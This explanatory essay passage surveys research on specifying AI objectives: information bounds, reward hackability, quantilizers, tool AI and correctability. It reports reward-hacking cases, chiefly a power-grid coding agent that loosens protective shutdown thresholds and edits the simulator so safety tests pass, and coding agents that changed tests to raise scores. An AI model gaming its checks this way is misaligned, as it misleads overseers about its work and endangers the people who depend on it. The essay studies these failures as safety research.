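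*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) estimates how much designers would have to tell an AI to prevent such disasters. In its example, a coding agent runs a power grid and is scored on the number of outages and on simulated safety tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the thresholds that trigger them, then edits the simulator so that the tests still pass. Designers could forbid both tricks after seeing them, but there are too many possible tricks to list in advance.

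Their theorem is about an agent that understands its surroundings perfectly and maximises a fixed objective that depends only on outcomes. To get an acceptable average result, the objective must contain at least this many bits of information about what people want:

(1/p) × D(V, v)

V is the lowest acceptable average result, and v is slightly more than the agent would achieve by maximising a random objective. D is the KL divergence between two yes-or-no variables with probabilities V and v. If V is 0.5 and v is 0.001, D is about 4 bits. The other term, p, is the chance that the agent could bring about the most attainable outcome if it tried. If p is one in a billion, the designers must supply at least 4 billion bits, or about half a gigabyte. They need so much because any one good outcome they describe will probably be out of reach, so they have to describe many alternatives.

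Marklund and colleagues expect the real figure to be far higher, perhaps millions or billions of terabytes. But their theorem assumes that the value of one outcome reveals nothing about the value of any other, whereas someone who knows that a blackout in March is bad can infer that one in April is bad too. A second version of the theorem lets the agent generalise perfectly within groups of similar outcomes, but not at all between groups. But a few broad facts, such as that people don't want to die, rule out a vast number of outcomes across many groups, so the real figure could be much smaller.

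### When one reward can stand in for another

Designers often use a simple reward in place of the one they really care about. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, asked when this is safe. They call two rewards hackable if some change in behaviour raises one and lowers the other. More precisely, there must be two policies (ways of behaving), π and π′, such that

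J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

where J₁ and J₂ are the expected totals of the two rewards.

In their example, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and its owner values each clean room at 1. If the designers reward only the attic, the robot scores more for cleaning the attic than for cleaning the bedroom and kitchen, although the owner would prefer the latter. If they reward both the attic and the bedroom, the robot can't raise its score by switching to a set of rooms that is worth less to the owner.

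That is no longer true if the robot can choose at random. Cleaning only the kitchen scores 0 and is worth 1 to the owner. Tossing a coin to decide whether to clean the attic, and doing nothing else, scores 0.5 on average and is worth an average of 0.5 to the owner. Switching from cleaning the kitchen to tossing the coin therefore raises the score but leaves the owner worse off.

Skalse and colleagues proved that this problem affects every imperfect substitute if the robot can randomise freely. In that case, two rewards are unhackable only if they rank all policies in the same order or one of them gives every policy the same score. If the robot has only a finite list of policies, there is always a less exact substitute that is unhackable.

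The theorem uses a very strict definition of hackability, which counts any disagreement between two rewards, however small or unlikely, so it doesn't show that a reward must be exactly right. If the designers reward cleaning the kitchen at 0.9 instead of 1, the two rewards are hackable, yet a robot that maximises its reward still cleans all three rooms. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition is arguably too strict, and that a hackable reward won't necessarily be hacked. They cite experiments in which Alexander Pan and colleagues deliberately gave agents imperfect rewards in nine settings, and reward hacking occurred in five.

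In 2024, Laidlaw and colleagues proposed a looser definition, which compares the result with that of a reference policy. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) explains that the substitute reward must be correlated with the true reward, and that it is hackable only if maximising it produces a worse true result than the reference policy does. Suppose the reference robot cleans each room half the time, which is worth 1.5 to the owner. A robot rewarded for cleaning the attic and the bedroom produces at least 2, so its reward passes. A robot rewarded only for cleaning the attic might produce 1, so its reward fails. This definition is closer to what most people need, an AI that leaves them better off than they would be without it.

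### Searching less hard

Jessica Taylor proposed an agent, which she called a quantilizer, that doesn't look for the highest possible score. When MIRI announced her paper in November 2015, it gave the example of an AI that is told to make money on the stock market and might cause a crash because its utility function doesn't mention crashes.

A quantilizer starts with the actions that, say, a competent human trader might take, and the probability of each. It ranks the actions by expected utility and keeps the best fraction q. It then picks one of these at random, weighted by the trader's probabilities.

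Let γ(a) be the ordinary probability of action a. The actions that the quantilizer keeps have a total probability of q, so it divides each of their probabilities by q to make them add up to 1. The rest get a probability of zero. No action's probability can therefore exceed γ(a)/q. If c(a) is the harm that action a does, and is never negative, then

expected harm ≤ Σ (γ(a)/q) × c(a) = (1/q) × ordinary expected harm

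If the ordinary expected harm is 10⁻⁶ and q is 0.01, the quantilizer's expected harm is at most 10⁻⁴. For example, suppose the trader has a million equally likely plans and one of them causes a crash. The quantilizer chooses at random from the best 10,000. Even if the disastrous plan is one of these, the quantilizer has only a 1 in 10,000 chance of picking it. A maximiser would always pick it if it had the highest score.

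The bound applies to every kind of harm at once, including kinds that nobody has thought of. The designers can therefore leave something important out of the utility function and still have a guarantee. But the guarantee depends on several assumptions:

- *Ordinary actions are safe, and stay safe when an AI takes them.* A trade that is harmless when one person makes it may be dangerous when a million copies of an AI make it at once.
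- *Harm is never negative.* Suppose half the actions do 10 units of harm and half do 10 units of good. The ordinary average is zero, but a quantilizer could pick only harmful ones.
- *The AI has the right probabilities.* If it overestimates how often people take a dangerous action, it will take that action too often.
- *It chooses a whole plan at once.* Suppose a disaster requires three steps, and the trader takes each with an independent probability of one in 1,000. The ordinary chance of disaster is one in a billion. If the AI quantilizes each step separately with q = 0.01, the chance of each can rise to one in 10, and the chance of disaster to one in 1,000. If it quantilizes whole plans, the chance of disaster is at most one in 10 million.

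The same algebra limits the good a quantilizer can do. If a researcher has a one in a billion chance of finding a cure for some disease, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 has at most a one in 10 million chance. Raising that chance to 10% would require a q of 10⁻⁸ or less. The bound on expected harm would then rise from 10⁻⁴ to at least 100, which is too high to offer any protection. So quantilizers are promising for doing ordinary tasks somewhat better than people do, but not for achieving things that people almost never achieve.

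Marklund and colleagues proved a similar theorem for their own model. However little information the designers can supply, some combination of an objective and a limit on the AI's optimisation gives a better result than the best policy chosen without any knowledge of the world or people's values. This assumes that some of those uninformed policies are better than others. The theorem doesn't show how to find a suitable limit, and the gain might be tiny.

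Another way to tolerate mistakes is to make the AI uncertain about its objective, as in the off-switch game, but this works only if the AI's model of human reward is right.

### Tools and feedback

Karnofsky wanted to avoid giving a powerful AI an objective to pursue on its own. He used Google Maps as his example of a tool. It scores possible routes and displays the best one, and a user who dislikes the route can change the settings or ignore it. An agent would calculate the best route and then drive it. He thought programmers could nearly always separate the calculation from the action and leave out the action.

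He also expected a tool to help with specification, because people could use it to test a utility function, see which plans score highest, and look for mistakes before giving the function to an agent. This would provide the feedback that he thought a friendly AI theory lacked.

Yudkowsky replied that "just show people the plan" is easy to say in English but hard to specify, because the tool has to select what information to show its users, and that selection needs an objective too. He borrowed an example from a commenter. A patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The tool reports that he will certainly die soon, so he kills himself, which gets rid of the disease at no cost.

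People may also be unable to check the plans they receive. Yudkowsky pointed out that the full reason for a move recommended by the chess computer Deep Blue was a search through billions of positions. If a tool recommends a DNA sequence for a protein that will supposedly cure cancer, people can't confirm this just by reading the sequence.

Human approval still helps when people can understand the plan or test it on a small scale. For example, a bad route on a map is easy to spot. The check is weakest for plans far beyond what people could have devised, which are also the plans people would most want a very capable AI to make. People also skip the check when waiting for a person would be impractical. Yudkowsky noted that this is why cars adjust their fuel mixture and trading programs place orders without asking anyone. Coding agents that edit and run software on their own are a more recent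 example.

The case for feedback also applies to AI systems that are more than tools. In the example of the town, people could tell the robot to produce food while they need food most, then stop it when food and water both reach 2. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved that people can keep improving their situation by repeatedly updating an incomplete objective in this way. They need to know which attributes matter most to them at the moment, and the robot must not waste resources, change the world faster than they can react, or stop them from changing its objective.

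Feedback therefore makes it less important to specify everything people value and more important that the AI accepts correction. The town doesn't need the formula for its own welfare as long as people can tell what they are short of and the robot stops when they ask.

### Written principles

Leading AI developers train their models on examples, human feedback and written principles, rather than giving them an objective that anyone has proved safe. Anthropic calls its principles a constitution, OpenAI calls its own the Model Spec, and both are written in ordinary English.

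This approach still uses mathematical objectives, but people don't write all of them by hand. In a common method that Marklund and colleagues describe, people choose between pairs of outputs, and developers train a neural network to predict their choices. The developers then train the AI model to increase a reward derived from this network. They may combine it with rewards based on written principles or on tests, such as whether a program works. Skalse and colleagues concluded that learned rewards are almost certainly hackable. They recommended using these rewards only to train a system in a controlled setting, and validating the system before release.

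Developers also limit how far they optimise a model for its reward. They often keep it close to its pretrained version or stop training early, and then release it with its parameters fixed. The released model doesn't explicitly maximise the reward, so the theorems about perfect maximisers don't apply to it directly. It might still behave as if it had a goal of its own, and Marklund and colleagues consider it an open question when such systems are safe.

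Under this approach, people have to explain what they want well enough for a model that has learned from a great deal of human writing to interpret it, and then train the model to act accordingly. They no longer have to write a complete formula for what they value, which should make some omissions less dangerous. A parent's rule of "no cookies until your homework is done" has an unintended meaning in temporal logic, but a language model will probably interpret the rule as the parent intended. People also don't have to tell the model that they get bored. However, a model that can correctly describe what people value may still not act on it.

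Four of the five kinds of error can still occur:

- *Intent errors.* A company may write principles that ask for something harmful, and a model that follows them faithfully will do it.
- *Specification errors.* Principles can conflict, or fail to cover a new situation. Human ratings can also reward answers that only look good, which was the problem in ARC's contest about the diamond and the cameras.
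- *Assumption errors.* Developers may assume that a model will behave in new situations as it did in training, or that the people rating its answers can recognise a bad one.
- *Implementation errors.* Training may produce a model that doesn't follow the principles. Marklund and colleagues mention reports of coding agents that changed the tests for a program to improve their scores.

Without a proof, there are no proof errors, but developers have to rely on testing and on correcting models after release. They can fix a badly worded principle within weeks if users notice the problem and the damage is limited, but not if the model's behavior hides the problem or people can't recover from the first serious failure.
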